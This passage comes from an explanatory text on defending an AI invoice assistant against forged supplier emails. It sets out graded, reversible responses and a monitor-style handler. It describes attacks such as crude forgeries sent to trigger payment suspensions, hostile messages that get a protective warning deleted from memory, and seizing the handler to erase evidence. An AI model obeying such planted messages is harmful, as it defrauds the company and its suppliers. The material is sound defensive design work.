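A false alarm that blocks one invoice delays an honest supplier, but one that erases memories or removes permissions can affect hundreds of later invoices. With the detector from the million-input example, about 105 false alarms accompany each real one. If every response cost €50 in staff time and lost information, false alarms would cost the company about €5,260 for each attack it repaired, far more than the €1,840 at stake. The detector alone should therefore trigger only responses that cost very little. A mismatch with the supplier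 register is stronger evidence, because only frauds, mistakes and genuine changes of bank produce one.

The company can match the response to the evidence and begin with steps that it can reverse:

| Evidence | Response | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| A detector flags an email | Read it in a temporary branch and save no notes from it | Read the email normally |
| The account isn't in the register | Hold the payment and set aside notes from the email | Put the notes back |
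| The supplier says by telephone that it never changed banks | Delete those notes and rebuild the plan | Restore the saved copy |
| The assistant has accepted several forgeries for an unknown reason | Switch to the simple program and, if a manager approves, restore an old checkpoint | Return to the assistant and process the honest mail again |

A leaked password is an exception to this order. Changing it may lock employees out for an hour, but waiting for approval gives the thief more time to use it. The company should decide in advance which responses are urgent enough to skip approval.

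An attacker may also trigger an alarm on purpose. A competitor of the paper supplier could send crude forgeries in the supplier's name until the handler suspends all payments to the supplier. The handler can limit this by using the origin of the data to decide what to remove. After a forgery, the assistant should lose only the notes and plans derived from that email, while invoices that match the register and the purchase order go through as before. The suspension in the earlier example should then last only as long as the repair. To get a legitimate note removed, an attacker would have to get it labeled as derived from the forgery, which is possible if the tracking overestimates how far information has spread.

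Deleting text from the assistant's memory can increase risk. Suppose the memory contains the warning "Never accept bank details for supplier 4417 by email." If a hostile message makes the handler delete that warning, the assistant becomes easier to deceive. Progent can compare two lists of permitted calls and prove that one is narrower, but no such test exists for the effect of removing a sentence from a language model's memory. The company should therefore keep lasting rules in code or in a store that the handler can't delete from.

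Attackers have reason to target the handler, because whoever controls it can erase evidence, lock out employees or restore a corrupted checkpoint. Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor therefore apply to it too. It should be small enough to test thoroughly, and the assistant must not be able to modify it. It should accept only verdicts with fixed fields and never read the email itself. The company can also divide the handler's authority, so that one component can hold payments and withdraw rights by itself, but a person must approve restoring rights or deleting a large part of the memory. Each approval should cover one exact action and expire after use, as APPA's exceptions do.

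### Where the wrapper ends

Some of these mechanisms don't require access to the agent's internals. Progent can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools, so the company can change permissions without altering the agent's code. It is still a wrapper, but it keeps state. APPA's checks on tool calls can run in a similar place, but its temporary branches need control over what the model reads. CaMeL replaces the usual loop, in which a model reads each result and picks the next action, with a program and an interpreter. AWDRAT needs software that its developers have divided into interchangeable methods.

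The design stops being a wrapper when a verdict can change what the agent remembers, plans or learns. The company can then no longer switch vendors and keep the same defense, as it could with a wrapper, because the handler depends on how the agent stores its records. If the company can't search the vendor's memory by source, the handler may have to erase all of it. The company can avoid this by turning off the vendor's memory and storing the notes, with their sources, in its own database.
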